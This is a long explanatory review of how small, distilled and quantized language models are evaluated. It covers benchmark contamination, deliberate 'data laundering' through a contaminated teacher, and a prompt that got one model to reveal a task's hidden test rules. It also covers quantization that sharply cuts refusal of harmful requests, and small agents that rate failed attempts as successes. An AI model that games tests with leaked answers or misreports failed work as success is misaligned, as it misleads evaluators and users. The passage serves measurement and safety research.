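In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt problems and rewards it for correct answers. By 2025, several groups had noticed that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even when the rewards were random. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from training with random rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Qwen models had already memorised the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they showed each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Neither could complete any problems from the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which came out after both models. On AIME, an American school contest with 30 questions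 a year in the version researchers use, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 questions and none from 2025.

Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions, up to 20 steps long, that no training data could have contained. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these expressions. Random rewards had apparently helped on MATH-500 by making the model more likely to retrieve a memorised answer.

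This is strong evidence of a leak, but we can't work out from it how many points the leak added, because a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did have mathematical ability. After training with correct rewards, it did better on the random arithmetic than in the best of its original attempts, which the Llama model failed to do.

The finding matters for distilled models because DeepSeek built its smallest R1 students on Qwen2.5-Math models. If one of these students does suspiciously well on MATH-500, the leak may have come from its Qwen base model rather than the teacher.

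### Tests newer than the models

Yearly math contests such as the AIME supply new questions without anyone having to write them specifically for testing models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small reasoning models under uniform conditions. Models trained with reinforcement learning did significantly worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Scores fell less for models fine-tuned on worked solutions, many of which R1 had written. The researchers also found that these scores are very noisy. One question is worth 3.3 points, and rerunning a model with a different random seed could change its score by as much as 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

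Contests also vary in difficulty, so a comparison of two years can mislead. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 62.5% on AIME 2024, 45.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.0% on AIME 2026. Alibaba released the model in 2025, so it cannot have seen the 2026 questions. If leaked questions were the main reason for its scores, its 2026 score should have been the lowest. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of research on small reasoning models, recommends comparing old and new tests in this way and repeating experiments with models outside the Qwen family.

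*DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) presents 113 original programming tasks that have no published solution for a model to find. Low scores on such a test are hard to interpret. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro-preview, the best of its four models on older coding tasks, solved none of the 19 *DeepSWE* tasks considered for use. The model's scores on the older tasks might have been inflated, or the new tasks might just have been much harder.

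MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, among the strongest open-weight models of any size, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Most of the models' success carried over to the altered tasks, but part of it seems to have been specific to the original versions.

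More direct evidence of a leak for Kimi comes from Terminal-Bench, whose tasks have hidden tests that check the finished work. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers got Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

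### A teacher that has seen the test

Distillation can inflate a student's score in at least three ways. The teacher may have seen the test, the training material may come from questions like those on the test, or the student may copy the teacher's style without its ability.

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, produced a contaminated student on purpose:

1. They trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, until it scored about 95%.
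2. They trained a student on a different dataset, consisting of medical exam questions. The student learned to reproduce the numerical scores that the teacher gave to each possible answer.
3. They tested the student on GPQA-Diamond.

The student was a two-layer version of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by today's standards. With ordinary training on the medical questions, it scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give. After distillation from the contaminated teacher, it scored 73.9%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, although it had never trained on a GPQA question. It still reached 56.6% when the researchers replaced the medical answer options with random characters, so the medical content can't have been essential. Matching the teacher's scores on thousands of inputs probably made the student a rough copy of the teacher, including its memorised answers.

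The results were weaker for models more like today's. Llama students with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached only 36% and 39% after learning from a teacher that scored 100%. The method also needs the teacher's numerical scores, which a developer distilling another company's closed model usually can't get. All the tests were multiple choice.

A follow-up, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), includes the more realistic case in which students learn from the teacher's text alone. Students trained on a GPQA-trained teacher's answers to general requests gained an average of 4.8 points on GPQA-Diamond. Those trained only on number sequences the teacher had generated gained 3.2.

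The leak didn't cause all of these gains. As a control, the researchers trained a student on the output of a teacher that hadn't trained on GPQA. Number sequences from this clean teacher raised the student's score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for those from the contaminated teacher. Ordinary text from the clean teacher produced no gain, while text from the contaminated one raised the score by 5.1 points. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the leak accounts for about three extra correct answers with number sequences and ten with ordinary text. A contaminated teacher can therefore pass on some of its advantage through harmless-looking text, but in these experiments the effect was only a few points.

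### Training on questions that resemble the test

A teacher model that has never seen a test can also help inflate another model's score on it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. Training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on these raised its score on the test from 20% to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. Training the same Llama model on a broad collection of ChatGPT's conversations instead lowered its score from 20% to 15%.

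The student had practised one kind of question, so someone who saw only the scores of 27 and 31 would wrongly think that it had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. What it learned may well be correct and useful, but the score does not measure how well it does on other tasks.

Developers can contaminate training data without intending to. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists fine-tuning data with benchmark-like questions as a common source. Filters that search for matching strings of words can miss these questions, because a paraphrase changes a problem's wording but keeps its structure.

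### Style without ability

Gudibande and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare answers from the broadly trained models with ChatGPT's in a blind test. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general knowledge, these models did no better than before the imitation training, and sometimes worse. They had learned to sound like ChatGPT, and the share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, though some of those answers were completely wrong. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd workers' did.

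Copied style mainly inflates ratings by people or other models, and does less for scores on exams with fixed answers. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, small models were furthest behind in LM Arena's user votes, where they should do especially well if copied style were a big factor in current rankings.

### What reasoning distillation changed

In 2023, student models learned mostly from finished answers. Since R1, developers have often trained student models on long worked solutions, and they now start with much better small models. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that better starting models would help more than additional imitation data.

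The newer student models do learn skills that transfer. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that training on about 1,000 R1-style worked solutions was enough for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve nearly all AIME questions of medium difficulty. On hard questions, each further gain required a much larger increase in data. The models ranked in the same order on the newer AIME 2025, with the original model worst, those trained on a small number of worked solutions better, and those with large-scale training best.

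Even very small student models now do well on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 4-billion-parameter student in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) scored 88.5% on the 2024 contest and 83.3% on the 2025 contest, averaged over 64 attempts per question. Qwen3-14B, with more than three times as many parameters, scored 79.3% and 70.4%. The student's score fell less from 2024 to 2025, which is encouraging, although both contests were public before the paper came out.

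*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows roughly how much outright cheating can raise a small model's scores. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked solutions from OpenThoughts3, a collection generated by a larger model. The small model averaged 42.5% on six tests after training on 15,000 solutions, 53.3% after training on 10,000 solutions and three copies of the tests, and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million solutions and no test questions. Large-scale distillation raised the average more than training on the answers did, so a big improvement in a small model isn't in itself a sign of cheating.

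Some of the gain from worked solutions may come from learning a format. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier work in which student models still improved when trained on shuffled reasoning. A student can learn how to lay out an answer without following the argument. This improvement might carry over to new questions where the format still works, but we would learn little from it about how the model performs when the format no longer fits.

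### Is overfitting worse in distilled models?

It's reasonable to suspect that distillation inflates small models' benchmark scores, but nobody has shown how often this happens in the models people download, or whether it happens more than with other training methods. The experiments on contaminated teachers and test-like questions show only that it can happen. The Phi models, which Microsoft trained partly on text generated by larger models, scored lower on new arithmetic questions. That fits the suspicion, but Mistral's models scored lower too, and the Phi models differ from other families in many other ways. The longer lag of open models on private tests also fits, but those models are mostly large, and many of them may not be distilled.

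Large models overfit. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), contamination has a greater effect as models grow, because larger models can memorise more text word for word. Leaks also occur well before any fine-tuning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examines four base models, which have completed only the first and longest stage of training. After answering one test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out others that were not in its prompt, with their answers. Over the experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K.

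When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, dropping it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, but it shows how much two models at the same stage of training can differ.

Some small models, however, show little overfitting. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a family of compact models for robots and similar devices, reports that removing test questions that overlapped with the training data changed most scores by less than 2.5 points. This result deserves some caution because the developers checked their own models and their search may have missed some overlaps. The Qwen3 result on AIME 2026 is better evidence because the questions didn't exist when the model came out. It is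 also evidence about distillation, since Alibaba used it to improve the smaller Qwen3 models.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to train two copies of the same small model, one on a teacher's outputs and the other on a similar amount of material from other sources, and compare them on matched old and new questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues come closest to this, and in their study the models trained on worked solutions did better. But many of the reinforcement-learning models they tested were built from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, so both groups contained distilled models. For now, testers have no basis for deducting a standard number of points from a distilled model's score, so they have to test each model on questions written after its training.

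## Comparing a model before and after compression

Researchers give the original and compressed versions of a model the same questions under the same conditions. Compression is the only difference between the two versions, whereas separately built models can differ in many ways. If the results differ by more than chance allows, compression is the reason. Researchers can also compare the two versions question by question to find changes that don't show up in the average scores.

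Even an unchanged model doesn't always give the same answers. For *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on about 25,000 questions. On the second run, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. With different software or graphics cards, up to 2.8% changed. These models round numbers at every step of a calculation, and tiny differences in rounding can change an answer when the choice is close. A few changed answers after compression therefore don't show that it damaged the model.

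### What compression does to the parameters

At 4 bits, quantization rounds each parameter to one of sixteen permitted values. A common method divides the parameters into groups of 32 or 64 and spaces the sixteen values evenly between the smallest and largest parameter in each group. If a group runs from −0.75 to 0.75, the permitted values are 0.1 apart and no parameter moves by more than 0.05. If the largest parameter is 6.75 instead, the values are 0.5 apart, and parameters of 0.05 and 0.45 both become 0.25. One unusually large parameter therefore makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. Smaller groups limit this problem but take up more space, because the file has to record a scale and a starting point for each group. A "4-bit" model takes 4.5 bits per parameter with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

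Some parts of a model also tolerate rounding less well than others. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words to produce the next one. The parameters that determine which earlier words are relevant were more sensitive to rounding than those that pass on those words' information. Mixed-precision methods therefore keep sensitive parts at around 6 bits and round the rest more coarsely. In Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, Q4_0 files use 4 bits throughout and Q4_K files use mixed precision. Two other widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to decide how to round.

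Some pruning methods set individual parameters to zero, and others remove rows, columns or whole layers. Pruning often does more damage than 4-bit quantization. Kübler and colleagues tested a pruned version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model that had also gone through distillation. It lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, and 21% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Changed answers behind a stable score

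Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression breaks 50 of these answers and repairs 50 others:

| | Right after compression | Wrong after compression |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 750 | 50 |
| **Wrong before** | 50 | 150 |

A compressed model can have the same 80% accuracy as the original even though 100 of its answers have changed, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Few users will notice the 50 new errors if they are spread over every subject, but if they all concern drug doses, a hospital would have a serious problem that the accuracy score doesn't show.

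In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call these changes flips. They found them in nearly every compressed model they tested. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which stored parameters at 8 bits, caused almost no flips. Pruning had a similar effect. As the researchers removed more of the last layers of Llama 2 13B, the number of flips rose almost in a straight line, even when the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had barely changed.

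Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils, because the model's wrong answers tend to be closer choices than its right ones. On MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance more easily reverses a close choice, so one 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers become correct by chance, so most corrections are not evidence that the compressed model has learned anything.

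The same thing happens with newer models. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama 3.1 8B to Q4_0 and tested it on 1,838 questions about everyday physics. Accuracy went from 77.3% to 77.2%, but about 75 answers flipped, split almost evenly between right to wrong and wrong to right.

Counting flips can also miss changes. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two of the smallest models that Qamar and colleagues tested answered "true" every time, before and after compression, so they scored 62.2% both times with no flips. The researchers therefore also measured how much of a compressed model's next-word probability would have to shift between words to match the original's predictions. This measure shows how closely the compressed model follows the original, but not whether either is right. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the figure was 22% with Q4_0 and 5.5%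 with the mixed-precision Q4_K, although the two versions were within 0.1 points of each other in accuracy and needed similar amounts of memory.

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips predict worse performance in open-ended use. They gave models 80 two-part conversations and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.4, and its 4-bit versions scored 6.8 to 7.0. The researchers also read the replies themselves and found that one 4-bit version often ignored instructions. For example, it included a book from 1954 in a list that was supposed to start after 1980. However, some compressed versions of the smaller models scored higher than their originals, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's grading.

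Kübler and colleagues object that flips alone don't establish damage. An 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, while a 4-bit version flipped 12.6% and lost 1.7 points. They recommend measuring the share of flips that go from right to wrong. In the example above, that share is 50 out of 100, the average result if each flip were a coin toss. If compression instead broke 65 answers and repaired 35, accuracy would fall to 77%. A hundred coin tosses produce 65 or more heads only about once in 570 tries, so the damage would almost certainly be real. Someone who compared only the two scores, 80% and 77%, as if they came from separate samples would calculate about a one in 20 chance of seeing such a drop without real damage, and might dismiss it as noise.

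With enough questions, this method can detect losses as small as 0.3 points, so the loss of up to 2% that Dutta and colleagues called negligible can be real. Their main point still holds, though. A company that has checked how a model behaves in its own product may care if 9% of answers change, even if the average stays the same.

### How many bits a model can lose

Mild quantization often has almost no effect on benchmark scores. Kübler and colleagues tested four 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and all scored within about 0.1 points of the original. More recently, *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, described a family of six open models. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for the five models released in llama.cpp's format, over seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.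 The 36B model uses about 4 billion parameters at a time.

| Model | Original (16 bits) | 8 bits (Q8_0) | 6 bits (Q6_K) | 5 bits (Q5_K_M) | 4 bits (Q4_K_M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36B | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 32B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| 7B | 79.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| 3.7B | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| 0.9B | 58.8 | 57.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 53.5 |

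The two largest models score slightly higher at 4 bits, which is probably noise, while the 3.7B model loses 6.9 points. Dutta and colleagues had also found fewer flips in larger models, perhaps because these have more capacity to absorb the errors.

This matters in practice for people with one graphics card. Q4_K_M files take about 5 bits per parameter, so the 32B model needs roughly 22 GB. The uncompressed 7B model needs 18 GB and scores six points lower. For a given amount of memory, a heavily compressed larger model can be much more capable than an uncompressed smaller one. A risk assessment that covers only small models in their original form would miss this.

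The damage from compression depends on what gets rounded and which software runs the model, as well as on the number of bits. Kübler and colleagues used 8 bits for Llama 3.1 8B's attention calculations and its stored record of earlier text, but left its parameters unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, more than in any of the four versions with 8-bit parameters. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 18%, down from 57% before compression. A spot check of the same file in another program showed a much smaller drop, so the first result alone would have greatly underrated the model. The researchers suspected a bug in the original software.

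### Rare cases, other languages and long inputs

An average score can hide the complete loss of a rare ability. If 1% of a test's questions require that ability and the compressed model fails all of them, the score falls by at most one percentage point. Early evidence came from image recognition. Dutta and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues, including *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2021), which showed that compressed image classifiers became more biased although their accuracy held up. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) likens languages with little training text to rare features, which compression harms disproportionately.

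Languages are a good test of this idea because researchers can ask the same questions in each. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), 4-bit quantization of the 35-billion-parameter Command model generally did more harm in languages that neither use Latin script nor belong to the Indo-European family. The gap widens when smaller models are compressed more severely. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026), quantizing models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to 3 bits raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts text less well.

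English-only tests can therefore make compression look harmless when it isn't. *UniComp* (2026) compares pruning, quantization and distillation. On the paper's scales, a Llama model compressed with GPTQ scored 99.9 for knowledge and 90.1 for multilingual tasks. After pruning with Wanda, the scores were 83.7 and 68.2. The difference was smaller for a Qwen model. *UniComp* did not find consistently larger losses in languages with little training text than in those with a lot, which is evidence against the simplest version of the rare-features explanation.

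Part of the damage may come from the sample text that some quantization methods use. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B predicted text in ten languages best when the samples were multilingual. GPTQ was more sensitive to the choice of language than AWQ was. But quantization doesn't always do much harm outside English. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) tested older models in Arabic, English and several Indian languages, and found that 4-bit and 8-bit versions largely kept their accuracy, while aggressive pruning lowered it significantly.

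Long inputs are another weak point. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that the accuracy of 4-bit models at finding information in inputs of 128,000 tokens fell by up to 23% on average. The drop could be five times as large in other languages as in English. The K2 Team also cautions that its own results on short inputs don't establish how accurate its models are on the longest inputs they accept.

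### Refusal after compression

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Compression can undo some of this training, or restore some of the knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. It can also leave refusal unchanged or increase it. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

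The compression method can affect refusal far more than the number of bits does. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) used several methods to compress six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, and had another AI model judge whether they refused harmful requests. The table gives the largest change in refusal for any model, in either direction.

| Method | Nominal bits | Largest change in refusal (percentage points) |
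|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

Nine of the compressed versions looked fine on a standard measure of text quality, which scores similarity to a reference answer. On a second measure of refusal, though, they refused 12 to 68 points less often than the originals. A developer who checked quality first and tested safety only when something looked wrong would probably have released them. The quality measure is crude. For Llama 3.2 1B it rose by 8 points as refusal collapsed, so it can't have been measuring ability alone. Kadadekar also tested truthfulness, bias and resistance to hostile prompts. Each quality measure moved in the same direction as each safety measure in some models and in the opposite direction in others, so no quality score could replace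 a safety test.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found changes in both directions among three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 hostile prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% before compression and 34.8% after a common 4-bit method. Of these prompts, 54 worked only on the original and 13 only on the compressed version, so the change is very unlikely to be chance. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of an attack, so it was not better at recognising harm. With the same method, Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test of how easily refusal gives way, producing harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. In Kaya's own blind labelling, the increase was 19 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either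 test.

At 8 bits, 3% to 10% of the replies in the second test changed between harmful and harmless, but about as many changed in each direction, as with right and wrong answers. A single request that the original refuses and the copy accepts is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of compression.

Studies disagree about whether quantization weakens refusal. The direction of the change seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between methods. When Kaya added random errors of the same size instead, their effects on refusal averaged out to nearly zero, so the models didn't have a typical reaction to any disturbance of their parameters. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, refused more after Kaya's default 4-bit method but 23 points less after AWQ in Kadadekar's tests, though the prompts also differed. The studies agree on Q4_K_M, which left refusal unchanged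 in the two models Kaya tried it on and moved it by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's six. That is encouraging for people who use Q4_K_M files, but all the models were small and most are old.

### Refusal across sizes in one family

*K2-Horizon* instead compares six models, from 375 billion parameters down to 0.9 billion, on the same 88 safety tasks in English. The average score for refusing clearly harmful requests fell from 0.976 for the largest model to 0.873 for the smallest. The smallest still refuses most such requests, but it fails about five times as often (12.7% against 2.4%). Models down to 7 billion parameters resisted prompts designed to get around refusal about as well as the largest. The smallest models' scores fell furthest on truthfulness, physical safety and ethical judgement, including whether they give in to a user who is wrong. Recognising that helping with a home repair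 could lead to electrocution probably takes more understanding than recognising that a request for a bomb is harmful.

The team trained each model separately, so this compares sizes rather than the effects of compression. Four of the models share the same first stage of training, but the largest and the smallest had different amounts of data, and the later stages also varied, so size is probably not the only reason for the drop from 0.976 to 0.873. The tests also used fixed prompts, and a person who adapts to the model's replies would probably succeed more often.

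Some weaknesses were about the same at every size. The largest model refused roughly half of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and it scored only 0.760 on refusing requests for help with cyberattacks. The K2 Team therefore attributes these weaknesses to the training method rather than to model size.

### Lower robustness and lower capability

Compression can make a model refuse less often, which raises the risk of misuse, and at the same time make it less capable, which lowers the risk because its help is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and half of its answers to those requests work, so it gives working help for 5% of all harmful requests. Rough compression might double compliance to 20% but reduce the share of those answers that work to 20%, lowering the overall rate of working help to 4%. Gentler compression that also doubled compliance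 but kept the share that work at 45% would raise the overall rate to 9%. The most worrying compressed models are therefore those that refuse less but keep their abilities, and Kadadekar's results suggest that such models exist.

Which effect matters more also depends on who is using the model. Refusals do little to stop a determined attacker who can retrain a downloaded model, so in that case the risk depends mostly on what the model can do. Lower robustness is a greater risk for ordinary users. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, a model that has become less truthful may do harm precisely because it is less capable.

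The two effects are easy to confuse in tests where a model acts on a computer. On 254 harmful tasks of this kind, the 32B K2-Horizon model avoided giving usable help in 59.1% of cases and the 375B model in 58.3%. On harmless tasks, however, the 32B model succeeded only 66.7% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the larger model. The K2 Team concludes that the similar safety scores partly reflect "an absence of capability rather than a presence of restraint". The 0.9B model avoided giving usable help in 90% of harmful web tasks, compared with 65% for the 375B model, but in none of the tasks that required running malicious code. The numbers of tasks are small, but the most likely explanation is that the 0.9B model often couldn't operate the websites. Better software around the model, or a little extra training, could remove that protection even if the model's tendency to refuse stayed the same.

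## Agent tests on long tasks

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands and using the results to choose its next step. One task may take hundreds of these steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.5%. Even a test with 1,000 single-step questions couldn't reliably detect this half-percentage-point difference. But if any error ruins the task, the first model completes 100 steps 37% of the time (0.99 to the 100th power) and the second 61% of the time.

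Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chance of success s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two models have a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 69 and 138 steps, and an 80% chance of completing tasks of about 22 and 45 steps. When accuracy is near 100%, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can handle, so a small model that almost matches a frontier model on short questions may manage only half as many steps.

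The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk of error and that the model never repairs a mistake. Real agents often do repair mistakes. A programming agent that runs its code will see the error message and can try again. If the 99% model caught and fixed half of its mistakes, it would do as well as the 99.5% model, and if it fixed nine out of ten, it would complete 100 steps 90% of the time. But one error can also make later errors more likely. A model that is 99% accurate for 50 steps and 97% accurate for the next 50 succeeds only 13% of the time. A tiny difference on short tests could therefore matter a great deal on long tasks, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

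### Errors in a very simple long task

Sinha and colleagues designed a task whose difficulty came almost entirely from its length. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

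All the models except the two smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Their accuracy then fell at different rates, more slowly for the larger models within each family. Even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which contradicts the constant-risk assumption. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varying the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so text length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends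 to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long, error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models that worked through each turn before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. One possible reason is that they didn't refer back to those answers. Even with reasoning, larger models lasted longer than smaller ones. Telling models to recheck their totals was less successful. It helped Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled the available space, and Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

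A real agent would add the numbers with a short program and never make these errors, so the test is weak evidence of how long any model can work in practice. Sinha and colleagues call success on it necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. They also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in such a task was the mistake. The addition test does show that models with the same near-perfect score on one step can differ widely over 15 steps, and that size is one reason.

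### Two small models and a large one at the command line

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents on more realistic work, such as configuring systems, repairing code and processing data through a computer's command line. It compared GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, with two models that have 9 billion parameters each. These were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. The tasks came from two sets, the easier OpenThoughts-TBLite, with 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89. Each model tried every task 32 times, starting afresh each time, and the task's own tests graded the result.

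On the easier set, GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% of tasks in a single attempt and Tmax-9B solved 55.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. When a task counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded, GLM-5.2 solved 92.0% and Tmax-9B 84.0%, a gap of 8.0 points. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 42.0% to 85.0%, slightly above Tmax-9B. The extra training seems to have made Tmax-9B more reliable on these tasks without increasing the number it could solve at least once in 32 attempts.

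Repeated attempts helped less on the harder set. Tmax-9B rose from 31.5% with one attempt to 61.8% with 32, about what GLM-5.2 scored with one (62.3%). GLM-5.2 stayed clearly ahead when it also had 32 attempts. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 21.6% to 56.2%. If it had had a 21.6% chance on every task, it would have solved practically all of them in 32 attempts, but it never solved 44% of them. Some tasks were too hard or nearly too hard for it, and running a small model again can't make up for its weakness on tasks like those.

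If all attempts were equally long, 32 attempts by a 9-billion-parameter model would take about seven times as much computation as one by GLM-5.2, but they could all run on a graphics card that someone already owns.

#### Finding the attempt that worked

Making 32 attempts at a task helps little if the user can't tell which one succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues had each model read the logs of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at a task, score each attempt from 0 to 1, and choose the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of chosen attempts that had actually succeeded.

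| Who chose the attempt | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4 | 37.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| A perfect judge | 85.0 | 56.2 |

All three models did better than chance, but none came close to judging perfectly. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 closed 53% of the gap between random and perfect choice, while the small models closed 28% and 31%. In one task, registering a machine-learning model, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. GLM-5.2 picked out the successful attempt.

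The difference depends on which model's attempts are being judged. On the easier set, it was even larger when the attempts came from Tmax-9B or GLM-5.2. On the harder set, GLM-5.2 had a much smaller lead on those attempts, closing 52% of the distance while the small models closed 41% to 47%.

This weakness matters less when the task comes with a way to check the result. If a program has to pass a known set of tests, its user can tell whether it passes and so benefit from the full 85%. The weakness matters more for work such as a research summary or a system change that nobody will test until later. Repeated attempts also help little when a failed one does lasting damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

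#### Predicting success

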